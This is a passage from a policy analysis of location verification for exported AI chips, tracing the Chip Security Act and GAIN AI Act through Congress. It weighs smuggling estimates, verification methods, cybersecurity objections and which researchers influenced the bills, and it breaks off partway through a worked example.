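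A chip can still look nearer than it is if the regulator assumes that signals travel slowly. Ordinary internet traffic takes long detours. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the straight distance is about 7,500 km. If a regulator estimates distance from typical traffic, a smuggler can lease dark fibre (spare, unshared cable capacity) and return replies faster than the regulator expects. IAPS puts the cost of such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk at $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is not much for someone moving chips worth hundreds of millions. Signals on dark fibre can't exceed the fibre limit in the formula, but signals on a radio or laser link could, and only the vacuum limit is safe against that.

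A relay alone doesn't help the smuggler much. If a chip that should be in Malaysia is in Shenzhen, the smuggler can have an ordinary computer in Malaysia answer for it. Without the key, that computer has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, so the reply comes back late. But if the smuggler has copied the key, the computer in Malaysia can sign the challenge itself and pass every time.

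The method therefore depends on keeping the key secret. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's documents show the key stored on the chip itself, where it is very hard to extract. But Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract it. They propose recognizing each chip by small quirks in its hardware instead, and re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Smugglers have physical access to their chips, so the cost of extracting each key probably matters most. Large-scale smuggling would be slow and expensive if a laboratory had to take apart every chip to get its key. But a software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would leave the checks of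 little use until someone fixed it.

Pings also can't reach chips that are offline, including those in a warehouse or on a ship, when much diversion takes place, and those in data centers that their owners deliberately keep off the internet. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a missing response is useful information, since there is no longer evidence that the chip is in the right place. This seems right as long as BIS has a list of which chips should respond, and not too many honest owners' chips stop responding too.

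Finally, the network needs enough servers, especially around China, and someone has to protect them. IAPS cites research showing that an attacker who controls a third of these landmark servers can shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. Its 2024 report estimated that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the later estimate is small compared with the value of the chips.

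Researchers have demonstrated the basic method on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers. Estimates of how long a real system would take vary. One from IAPS was as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but allows two to four years. The estimates may differ partly because they assume different levels of security, since it is much easier to get an H100 to answer a ping than to make the answer trustworthy when the chip's owner is trying to cheat.

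### Audits, inventories and other checks

On-site inspection is the older alternative, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how it would work. The company first hands over its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. Inspectors then visit, compare a random sample of chips with the list, and photograph what they find. BIS could do this itself or accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. Without a reliable inventory, inspectors can count the chips in a building but can't tell whether they are the right ones.

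People can fool inspectors too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. An inspector would have caught the dummies by switching on a sample of the machines, and even more easily by having them sign a challenge.

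Avellar and Grunewald also compare methods that fall between a ping and a visit. The ratings below are theirs.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | High | Not invasive | Can't reach chips that are offline or in transit |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Expensive, and companies can stage equipment |
| Chip returns at short notice | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a registry and trained staff abroad |
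| Staff-led video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, only at setup | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Export paperwork | Low | Not invasive | Forged documents and hidden owners |

These ratings are judgments, and Grunewald works at IAPS, which originally proposed the ping method for AI chips. A "high" rating seems generous for pings, because nobody has tested them at scale against determined smugglers.

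Under a short-notice return scheme, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If an owner has diverted a share *f* of its chips and BIS requests *n* of them, the chance of requesting at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Twenty requests would include a missing chip 88% of the time if 10% of the chips were missing, but only 18% of the time if 1% were. Returns are therefore good at catching large diversions but poor at catching small ones. The burden on honest owners looks tolerable, since a data center in one study was already replacing about 0.45% of the 1,056 Nvidia chips studied each year because of faults.

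None of these checks shows who is using a chip. A server in Singapore may belong to an American cloud company or to a Chinese firm's front company, and a ping gives the same result for both. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods, with pings as a continuous first check and visits where the pings look odd. This makes sense for BIS, which has few staff, but the visits would still require investigators, so location verification would reduce the need for them less than its low cost suggests.

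### The cybersecurity objection

The main technical argument against the bill, made by Luke O'Grady for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that a feature meant to catch smugglers could help hackers. American companies would use the same chips as foreign ones, so a flaw in the location feature could reveal where chips in US military or government systems are. A worse flaw might let an attacker disable them. O'Grady also worries that the bill would have officials study ways to alter the functions of smuggled chips, which he sees as a step towards a remote kill switch. He compares the plan to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in it a year later, and the program collapsed.

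Safety advocates have answered most of this. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that a ping reveals only a rough position, within about 50 miles, and gives nobody access to the chip's data or control over its work. Pings need only a software update to security features Nvidia already sells for other purposes, whereas the Clipper chip was special hardware for reading private messages. Owners of offline sites could choose audits. The group also argues that the bill bans kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring one. It does not settle whether a company could add a kill switch or a later law could demand one.

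The reply is mostly convincing if chips only have to answer pings. Any new software adds some risk, but a small program that signs a number is much less dangerous than one that can shut a chip down. The objection is stronger against features that might be added later. In the report that proposed location checks, IAPS also discussed "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip that couldn't prove where it was. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module that would stop a chip from running without an up-to-date licence, and noted that the government could have such features built in now and use them later. So O'Grady didn't invent the connection between location checks and remote control. CNAS also conceded that existing security features need hardening before anyone relies on them against a well-resourced attacker.

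Some of the critics' fears were about these wider plans from the start. In April 2024, more than a year before the bill, the security blogger struct (2024) compared the CNAS proposal and a similar one from RAND to the copy protection that media companies put on films and music. Whether pings lead to kill switches depends on future decisions by Congress and BIS, so it can't be determined by examining the software.

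### The people behind the proposals

The technique of locating a computer by timing its replies is years older than compute governance. In *Determining Physical Location on the Internet* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier highlighted a scheme for confirming where a web user was, which could help prevent fraud and enforce online gambling rules. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) applied signed pings to blockchain networks, whose members may profit from lying about their location. Researchers writing about AI chips adopted the method and noticed that the chips already had most of the parts it needed.

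On 8 January 2024, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, which CNAS (2024) announced as a collaboration with IAPS. The three gave misuse as the reason for controlling chips, naming mass surveillance, cyberattacks and new biological weapons. They expected the chips' features to be used first for export enforcement, and hoped the same features could later be used to check compliance with international agreements on training AI models. A China hawk would welcome the first use but has much less reason to want the second. Fist went further in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), suggesting that chips could prevent a company from deploying a model until the model had passed a safety test.

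RAND's report on hardware-enabled mechanisms came out the same month, with Gabriel Kulp as lead author. It proposed licences that limit how much computing a chip can do before its owner has to renew them, and chips that communicate freely only with a fixed set of others. Both restrict what a chip can do and have little to do with its location. They would help to control large training runs anywhere, and they have less in common with Cotton's bill than critics sometimes suggest.

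In their April 2024 location report for IAPS, Asher Brass and Aarne presented pings mainly as a way to enforce export controls, and recommended adding them to chips soon for that purpose. But they also wanted regulators to be able to find large clusters of chips that might be training AI models. In August 2024 Aarne and Petrie joined two researchers from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in proposing more elaborate hardware controls. Their paper, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, started from the need for international governance of AI.

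The clearest safety motive appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They warned that AI could help rogue actors cause a catastrophe and that a race for superintelligence could set off a conflict between great powers. According to AI Frontiers, they argued for location checks similar to the ping method. In a follow-up post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they explained that they mainly wanted to keep large numbers of chips from terrorists and rogue states, and treated denying chips to powerful countries as a separate question. They compared chips to nuclear material, which every major power wants the others to keep track of. Hawks and safety advocates could therefore support the same check while worrying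 about different smugglers.

These findings were hardly independent. Aarne worked on three of the reports, and IAPS thanked Fist, Kulp, Petrie and Grunewald for their input on its location paper. The others would probably have carried on without any one of these researchers, but the whole group would have been harder to replace, since few other people were writing about this for policymakers in 2024.

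IAPS's location paper lists no funder, and neither does CNAS's online summary of its report. A donor's priorities would in any case be weaker evidence of motive than the uses the researchers proposed for location checks. Those uses show an interest in governing AI, but the reports also include an argument about export controls that doesn't depend on that interest.

### How many chips were smuggled?

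The same small group produced much of the early research on smuggling. In October 2023 CNAS published a report by Fist and Grunewald, and IAPS published one by Grunewald and Michael Aird that year. When Cotton introduced his bill in May 2025, CNAS was preparing a new estimate for 2024. AI Frontiers reported a central figure of about 100,000 chips, with a range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the model's assumptions. CAIS Action Fund later used a figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

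The range is much more informative than either central figure, because modellers have to estimate the total from the smuggling cases that have come to light, and small changes in their assumptions can change it enormously. The dollar value is also uncertain. Burga priced 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion. The higher figure implies $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, perhaps because it includes whole servers or smugglers' markups.

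IAPS and others have also collected individual cases. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor, relabel them and send them on to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000. Journalists have found a Shenzhen vendor arranging a delivery worth over $100 million, and the *Financial Times* traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China within three months. About 8,000 other chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

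A list of cases is fairly concrete compared with a model, but it leaves out smugglers nobody caught, may count the same chips twice, and can include offers that never became deliveries. As a rough check, the Russian case works out at about $37,500 a chip. At that price, the *Financial Times* figure would be about 27,000 chips in three months, or 107,000 a year if the pace held. That is close to the CNAS central figure, but it comes from a different period and assumes a price, so it mainly shows that 100,000 isn't absurd.

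Even the bottom of the range, tens of thousands of smuggled chips, could equip a serious AI developer. DeepSeek claims to have 10,000 Nvidia chips, and outside estimates put its stock at around 50,000. Grunewald estimated that smuggled chips provided between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models. Nvidia's claim that there is no evidence of diversion, which Jensen Huang has also made in public, is very hard to reconcile with the recorded cases. By April 2026 it was common to tell official bodies that the trade was worth billions, as Lohn (2026) did in *Andrew Lohn Testimony* before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

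Safety-minded researchers at CNAS and IAPS estimated how many chips were being smuggled, which gave the bill's supporters a convenient total. Supporters would have had plenty of evidence of smuggling without it. Newspapers were investigating, prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men, and the House China committee had published its own findings on DeepSeek before Cotton introduced the bill.

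### Did a hawk or an official propose it first?

Officials were interested in security features on chips before any of the 2024 reports appeared. BIS asked for comments on the subject in its October 2023 rule, and CNAS cited the request as a sign of government interest. The request covered a broad area, though, and academics had suggested registries of AI chips earlier that year.

According to Burga, BIS later made one type of approval for foreign data centers, the National Validated End User authorization, depend on whether the applicant could verify that its chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS named delay-based checks as a possible method. Burga doesn't date the change, but it seems to have been part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which BIS revised its approvals for data centers, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.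 If so, an official version of location verification existed two months before "Superintelligence Strategy" and four months before Cotton's bill.

It also came nine months after the IAPS report. BIS may have got the idea from that report, from replies to its 2023 request, or from its own engineers, and the order of events fits all three. The timing does make it less likely that Hendrycks and his co-authors brought the idea to Washington in March 2025, since BIS had apparently already written it into a rule.

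No comparable proposal from a China hawk seems to predate IAPS's. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* makes a conservative case for location checks, but it was written to support a bill that already existed. Hawks had long wanted to stop diversion, and federal investigators were hiding trackers in some shipments by 2024, so there was demand for something like location checks. IAPS added a method that could run on existing chips, with a rough cost estimate and a list of its weaknesses.

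Someone else would probably have suggested using pings to check a chip's location eventually. The technique was public, companies already sold location checks for other purposes, and Nvidia has since built tracking software. The researchers plausibly made the most difference to the timing. By the spring of 2025, a Senate office that wanted to act on smuggling could find a worked-out proposal and people ready to explain it. Without the 2024 research, Cotton might still have introduced a bill against diversion that May, but it would more likely have relied on inspections, penalties or more money for BIS.

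## The Chip Security Act of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, three days before Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted the Commerce Department to write two rules. One would require a way to check that exported chips were where their licences allowed them to be. The other would stop chips from booting up if they weren't properly licensed. A House version of Cotton's bill followed on 15 May. Both bills required location checks but not the boot-up block, which was central to Foster's AI safety goals.

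### Ten days in May

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, and Krishnamoorthi, its top Democrat, already supported location checks. Moolenaar planned to meet members of both chambers that week to discuss a bill. Foster said that much of the technology for the checks was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Two people with direct knowledge said Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips.

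Reuters quoted one expert by name, Tim Fist, who had co-written the CNAS report on governable chips and had since moved to the Institute for Progress. Fist said the checks would show only roughly which country a chip was in, but that BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate. The checks would let it set aside chips that were very likely where they were supposed to be and look into the rest. Fist, a compute-governance researcher, was explaining the idea in public before either bill existed, though he argued for it entirely on enforcement grounds.

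Cotton's office had probably started drafting before Foster spoke to Reuters, because three days is very little time to write such a detailed bill. The two plans were also similar. Foster wanted to give the Commerce Department six months to write its rules, and Cotton's bill gave it 180 days. Both combined a location rule with a more ambitious measure that would take longer. The two offices may have shared a draft or the same advisers, and Moolenaar's committee was well placed to connect them.

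The House version of the *Chip Security Act* copied Cotton's text almost word for word. The main difference is that Cotton's bill had the Commerce Department study further security features with the Secretary of Defense, while the House version left the Secretary out. This may have been meant to keep the House Armed Services Committee from claiming jurisdiction over part of the bill, but that is a guess.

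Reuters first reported that Foster was introducing the House bill, then corrected the story to say that Bill Huizenga was introducing it, with Foster as a co-lead. A Republican sponsor made sense in a Republican House. The eight sponsors were evenly split between the parties, and five held posts concerned with China or intelligence: Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford, and two members of his committee, Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer. The eighth sponsor was Ted Lieu of the Foreign Affairs Committee.

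President Trump was touring the Middle East that week and announcing deals to send AI chips there, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) noted. He had also just dropped the Diffusion Rule. A Republican uneasy about the deals could support location checks without opposing the president's sales.

### What the bill required

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) identifies the chips it covers by their classification numbers in the export rules. It also covers computers that contain these chips and anything that later falls under a similar number.

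The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before it was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The rule would apply to chips going to Britain as well as Malaysia, but not to chips that stayed in the United States.

The bill limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, so the department couldn't demand a new hardware design that would take years to develop. The bill defines a chip security mechanism as almost any software, firmware, hardware or physical protection, and it doesn't mention pings.

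Anyone with an export licence would also have to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. Reports about users matter because a location check can't show who is using a chip. But the bill doesn't require exporters to look for such information, so a seller that never asks about its customers would have little to report beyond what the location checks found.

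The Commerce Department could also keep a record of every covered chip, including its location and current user, and require licence holders to supply the details. The record would be similar to the chip registry that CAIS Action Fund wants, but it would cover only exported chips and keeping it would be optional. Foster later described the provision as a duty on manufacturers and distributors to maintain a database, which makes it sound more binding than it is.

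The last main part is a study of further mechanisms, due within a year. It would have to examine three kinds:

- protection against tampering
- "workload verification", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing
- ways to change what a chip can do if someone has acquired it illegally

The Commerce Department would also have to estimate the costs, any loss of performance and the risk of new security flaws. If it found a mechanism appropriate, it would have to require that mechanism on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. The department could therefore make a much more intrusive feature compulsory about three years after the bill became law, without another vote in Congress.

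Cotton presented the bill as good for trade as well as security. He named "Communist China" as the threat in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025), but also said that better security would let the United States expand access to its technology. The bill would have the department recommend each year, for three years, how to loosen export controls for chips with approved security features. Someone who wanted fewer powerful chips in the world would have little reason to ask for this provision.

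### What happened to the boot-up rule

Foster (2025) explained his second rule in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. Each chip would check for a valid licence whenever it started, using a trusted timer inside the chip's module to determine whether the licence had expired. The owner would have to renew the licence, perhaps every six months, or the chip would not start. Because the timer is in the module, this could work even in a data center with no internet connection.

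A location check can show that a chip is missing, but it leaves the thief with a working chip. Foster's scheme would disable the chip the first time it restarted after its licence expired. The scheme would be much harder to build than a location check, because it would have to stop anyone from bypassing the startup check or reinstalling older software with a known flaw. Foster had read Nvidia's public manuals and found them unclear about whether a debugging mode could bypass the startup check.

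Foster also had unusual ideas about who should issue the licences. Six or eight democracies control the technologies needed to make AI chips, and he did not want President Trump alone to decide who could run the chips. As an example, he suggested giving each of six countries one part of a cryptographic key, so that any four could issue a licence. Any three could then block a licence, even if the United States and the other two wanted to grant it.

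These licences would apply to American companies too. Foster imagined Elon Musk deciding he no longer had to report what he was doing with his chips, and the authorities raising it when his licence next came up for renewal. He said his "endgame" was to give international AI safety conferences something real to decide, namely the conditions for a licence to operate chips.

China hawks might also want smuggled chips to stop working, so the boot-up rule alone isn't evidence that safety advocates influenced the bill. But it is very hard to see why Cotton would want international licensing, which would give foreign governments a say over American data centers. Licensing is the clearest example from this period of an aim that only safety advocates held, and the bill doesn't include it.

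Foster may have chosen the argument for his audience of safety researchers, just as safety groups talk about China to Republicans. His talk also covered the dangers of chips reaching China, Russia and Iran, and he said he agreed with much of what the China committee was doing. But he had told Reuters about the boot-up rule before the bill was introduced, so he did not invent it for that audience.

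In the same talk, Foster described the result as "a study but not a mandate" for time-limited licences. The bill doesn't name such licences, but the department could study them as a way to change what an illegally acquired chip can do, or under a final item that lets it study any other method it chooses.

The reason for the change could have been technical. Foster told Reuters that the boot-up rule was more complex and that it was time to "begin discussions" about it. Cotton's office said that the longer timetable for further mechanisms reflected the years it takes to develop a new generation of chips. The reason could also have been political, since Foster said that he and Cotton "agree on approximately nothing". Both explanations are plausible, and a technically immature rule would have been easy for Foster to give up.

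### What the researchers' proposals became

The May bill required the least ambitious of the researchers' main proposals, the location checks that IAPS had recommended. These could work on existing chips, and nothing more elaborate could have met the 180-day deadline. CNAS and RAND researchers had described licences that a chip would need to keep running, but the bill could include these only as a possible subject of the study.

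Workload verification looks like the strongest sign of compute governance's influence on the bill. Researchers want it mainly to find out whether chips are being used in a large training run, including one by a company that obtained them legally. It isn't much help in finding a stolen chip. A China hawk could use it to learn, for instance, whether a data center in Malaysia was training a model for a Chinese company. But a senator's office thinking only about smuggling would probably not have thought of it, which suggests that someone familiar with the research contributed to the draft.

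The bill omits other parts of the researchers' agenda. It doesn't limit training runs, require models to pass safety tests before companies deploy them, give other governments a role or set rules for chips inside the United States. Those measures would have done the most to address dangers from AI that don't depend on China.

### Who was behind the text?

IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) presents the Chip Security Act as an example of "real legislative impact" and says that the act incorporated the institute's research on location verification. The letter doesn't identify a clause, a meeting or a congressional office to support this claim. It ends by asking for donations, so IAPS had an obvious reason to emphasize its role.

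The claim is still plausible. IAPS had published a detailed case for location checks 13 months before the bill, and its people were briefing policymakers in Washington. One of its estimates was that a system could be built in as little as six months, which matches the bill's deadline, but 180 days is a very common deadline in legislation, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. "Incorporating research" could also be true if a staff member read the report and never spoke to the people who wrote it.

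Foster could have supplied much of the technical thinking himself. He designed several computer chips as a physicist, and Reynolds (2025), in *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling*, calls him the only member of Congress with a PhD in physics. The system in his talk also differs from the one IAPS proposed, which used servers that might be hundreds of kilometres from a chip. Foster wanted a trusted device connected to the data center's own network, and thought a locked-down iPhone might be good enough.

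The phone would ping each chip, and a reply in less than 10 microseconds would show that the chip was within 1.5 km, or about a mile, of the phone (300,000 km per second × 0.00001 seconds ÷ 2). Pinging 100,000 chips one at a time would take only about a second of signal travel time. This method is far more precise than IAPS's, but someone would have to install a device in every data center, and the result is only as reliable as the satellite link that shows where the phone is.

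Foster's design shows that he did more than repeat a think tank's briefing, but he may still have had help with the basic idea. He told Reuters that "we've gotten enough input" to start detailed talks with chipmakers, and some of that input may have come from the researchers. Cotton's text doesn't mention the local device, so Foster's design had no more visible effect on the May bill than IAPS's servers did.

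The sponsors' public reasons were about China. Huizenga said he wanted to maintain America's technological advantage. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP said in *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025) that smuggled chips were powering state-controlled AI projects. In a statement carried by Big Rapids Daily News, the sponsors linked the bill to the committee's report on DeepSeek. Politicians choose reasons that will persuade others, so these statements don't rule out a private worry about AI. But there is no need to assume one, because Moolenaar and Cotton were already working on the problem for their own reasons.

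CAIS Action Fund's public support for the bill is poor evidence that the group wrote it. Its undated page, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, cites the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, so the group wrote the page at least two months after the bill's introduction. The page also praises the option of on-site audits, which the May text doesn't mention. It focuses on the Chinese military and America's lead in AI, and barely mentions the dangers of AI itself. The group's director had argued for location checks in March 2025, which is better evidence of early influence than the endorsement.

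Late support came from the hawks as well as the safety camp. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish think tank, listed its endorsement ten months after the bill was introduced. If a late endorsement showed that a group had no earlier influence, the same conclusion would apply to the hawks.

Lobbying filings could help date contacts between these groups and Congress, but they wouldn't settle who wrote what. Federal reports cover three months at a time and list the bills and chambers a group lobbied, but not who sent which paragraph to whom. A researcher who only answers a staff member's questions may not have to file at all. Neither Cotton in his press release nor Foster in his talk credits IAPS or any other group.

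Safety advocates deserve much more credit for the May bill if Foster's "endgame" makes him one of them, because he was the first to announce the plan and helped lead the House bill. But Foster said that getting agreement on detecting smuggled chips had been "like pushing on an open door". Moolenaar supported the checks, and Cotton introduced his bill before the House bill. A location bill would very likely have appeared in 2025 without Foster, perhaps with fewer Democratic backers and a narrower study.

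### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration adopted a softer version of the idea two months later. According to CAIS Action Fund, the AI Action Plan directs the government to explore location verification for AI chips, and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, confirmed that this work was under way.

The passage's commitment to explore location checks was much weaker than the bill's requirement for them within 180 days, but it made the bill easier for Republicans to support. They could now claim that voting for the checks carried out the president's plan, which was useful when Nvidia was lobbying against the checks.

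IAPS says that it contributed to the plan and that the passage on location verification reflects its recommendations. This is harder to assess than its claim about the bill, because by July the administration could have taken the idea from IAPS, the Chip Security Act, the Diffusion Rule's conditions for data centers, or Moolenaar. The plan shows that officials who did not want to slow American AI were comfortable with location checks, which makes any one group's advocacy look less essential.

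### The August redraft and the 2026 defense bill

Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the fiscal 2026 defense bill. His draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), is dated 29 August and differs greatly from the text he introduced in May.

| Idea | May 2025 bills | August 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Required within 180 days | Required within one year, with audits and some company certifications accepted |
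| Reports of diversion | Required | Required |
| Record of chips and users | Optional for the Commerce Department | Optional for the Commerce Department |
| Protection against tampering | Study | Study |
| Workload verification | Study | Removed |
| Changing what smuggled chips can do | Study | Removed |
| Boot-up licences | Not named, but the study could cover them | Not named, and the bill does not require kill switches |
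| International control of licences | Absent | Absent |

The clause about kill switches, which supporters later used to defend the bill, had appeared by the August draft but was in neither May text. It also covers geofencing, which would restrict a chip to certain places, much like the region locking IAPS had discussed. Because the clause bans neither feature, the department could still study "any other method" and later require improvements. Foster's boot-up rule had therefore become less likely but was still possible.

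Most of the other changes look like concessions to industry, although the draft doesn't show who asked for them. The draft exempted manufacturers that only make chips designed by others, as well as chips not marketed for AI data centers. Under the draft, the bill could not be read as requiring new location hardware. An American company that kept its chips under secure control could certify that they were all accounted for, which would suit the large cloud companies. The Commerce Department could offer faster licences for chips with better security, and could waive the requirements if foreign chips were undermining the bill's goals.

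The draft also named the researchers' method for the first time. It accepted "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server", which is almost exactly how IAPS described the method. Engineers used the word "landmark" for such servers long before IAPS did, but most congressional staff would not choose it, so the phrase is better evidence that the research reached the drafters than anything in the May text. However, the method was one of several options, and the same draft removed workload verification, which made the safety-minded researchers' larger aims less visible in the bill.

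The text was unfinished. It gave the department two years to complete its study but required it to report the results after one. One deadline was still a pair of question marks, and someone had left a note asking, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

The House Rules Committee, which decides what members may propose on the floor, didn't allow Huizenga's chip amendment. The House Committee on Rules' *House Report 119-255* (2025), published on 9 September, lists two other Huizenga amendments that it did allow, on military spending by NATO members and on China's efforts to acquire foreign ports. The House passed its defense bill the next day by 231 to 196 without the Chip Security Act, as Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) confirms. The final defense bill that Trump signed in December didn't include it either.

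The committee held no recorded vote on the chip amendment, so it is hard to say who stopped it. Democrats on the committee forced votes on 15 other proposals but not on this one, even though four Democrats sponsored the bill. The amendment may have been too roughly drafted, or the Foreign Affairs Committee may have wanted to deal with the bill first, as it did the following March, when it approved a rewritten version.

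The Rules Committee allowed an amendment from Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, LaHood, Gottheimer and others directing the Defense Department to prepare for advanced AI and assess what it would mean for national security, so it doesn't seem to have objected to the sponsors or to AI as a subject. That amendment concerned the Pentagon's own work, while Huizenga's would have imposed new requirements on Nvidia and its customers around the world.

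## The GAIN AI Act and its removal from the 2026 defense bill

The GAIN AI Act began with a dispute over an Nvidia chip. It would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones, and it got much further in 2025 than the Chip Security Act.

### The H20 reversal

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* treats the Act as a response to President Trump's decision to allow exports of the H20, a less advanced chip that Nvidia sells to China. Trump had planned to block the exports but changed his mind after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang lobbied him at Mar-a-Lago, according to the article. Members of Congress who disliked the sales had no easy way to stop them, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on export licences and answers to the president. But Congress could pass a law requiring BIS to refuse a licence whenever American buyers were still waiting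 for chips.

On 2 September 2025, Senators Banks and Warren proposed such a law as an amendment to the defense bill, printed in the Congressional Record as *SA 3714* (2025). Moolenaar filed almost the same text in the House that day. The U.S. House of Representatives file has a time stamp from 28 August, so the shared draft was probably at least five days old by then.

The amendment opened with a statement of Congress's views, which said that demand for AI chips far exceeded supply, that Americans were waiting months for them, and that production for China and similar countries was using capacity that could have served Americans. It then said that BIS should refuse licences for the most powerful chips and restrict weaker chips for as long as Americans were waiting to buy them. Only the policy on weaker chips had binding rules behind it. The policy on the most powerful chips was a plain ban,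 which suggests that the sponsors thought priority for American buyers was enough only for the weaker ones.

Banks said on Steve Bannon's podcast that the act was "simply an American first amendment", as quoted in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The description was shrewd because it let Republicans invoke Trump's own slogan while voting against the H20 sales he had allowed.

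Warren's reasons were probably different. She is the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and has spent much of her career fighting big companies. The amendment's opening statement says that small businesses, startups and universities should be in the best position to benefit from AI, which sounds more like her than like Banks. If so, helping smaller organizations was a third motive for the bill, besides rivalry with China and concern about the dangers of AI.

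Both senators could have wanted the GAIN AI Act without fearing advanced AI. The act is about who gets to buy chips, so the compute-governance reports of 2024, which mainly proposed features of the chips themselves, were not an obvious model for it.

### How American buyers would go first

In early November, Banks, Warren, Cotton and three other senators introduced a revised bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which sets out the procedure most clearly. It covers chips and computers that the export rules already classify as advanced, anything similar, and any chip that meets one of several performance thresholds. One threshold is 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its stored data. A chipmaker can cut a chip's processing power to stay under an export limit and still give it fast memory. Transformer notes that thresholds like the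 one for memory bandwidth brought the H20 within the act.

The rule applies to sales to a country of concern. In this bill, that means countries on two lists in the export rules, chiefly those under a US arms embargo, plus Hong Kong and Macau. It also applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in such a country, wherever they take delivery. The seller has to apply to BIS for a licence and certify that:

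- it advertised the chips publicly and gave American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them
- it gave preference to any American buyer that asked for some or all of them and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days
- it has no backlog of American orders for these chips or comparable ones, and can't reasonably foresee that the export will cause one, or cut critical production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months
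- it isn't offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans get

BIS must refuse the licence if the seller doesn't certify all this. If the seller does, BIS can still refuse for other reasons.

A backlog exists when a seller can't fill a documented request, such as a purchase order, within the industry's normal lead time. The request must give a quantity, a price and a delivery time. An American company's expression of interest alone doesn't count.

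If no American wants the chips, the seller says so in its application and BIS reviews the sale in the usual way. If an American buyer asks for them and then does nothing, the seller may be able to proceed under conditions that BIS would have to write within 90 days of enactment. BIS can't choose between American buyers, so a startup has no better claim than the largest cloud company. If Warren wanted to help small buyers, the bill does so only indirectly, by keeping more chips in the country.

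### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company in Shanghai wants 10,000 chips at $12,000 each, a total of $120 million. The seller posts a public notice and waits 15 business days. An American startup asks for 2,000 chips, a university asks for 500, and an American cloud company asks for 3,000.

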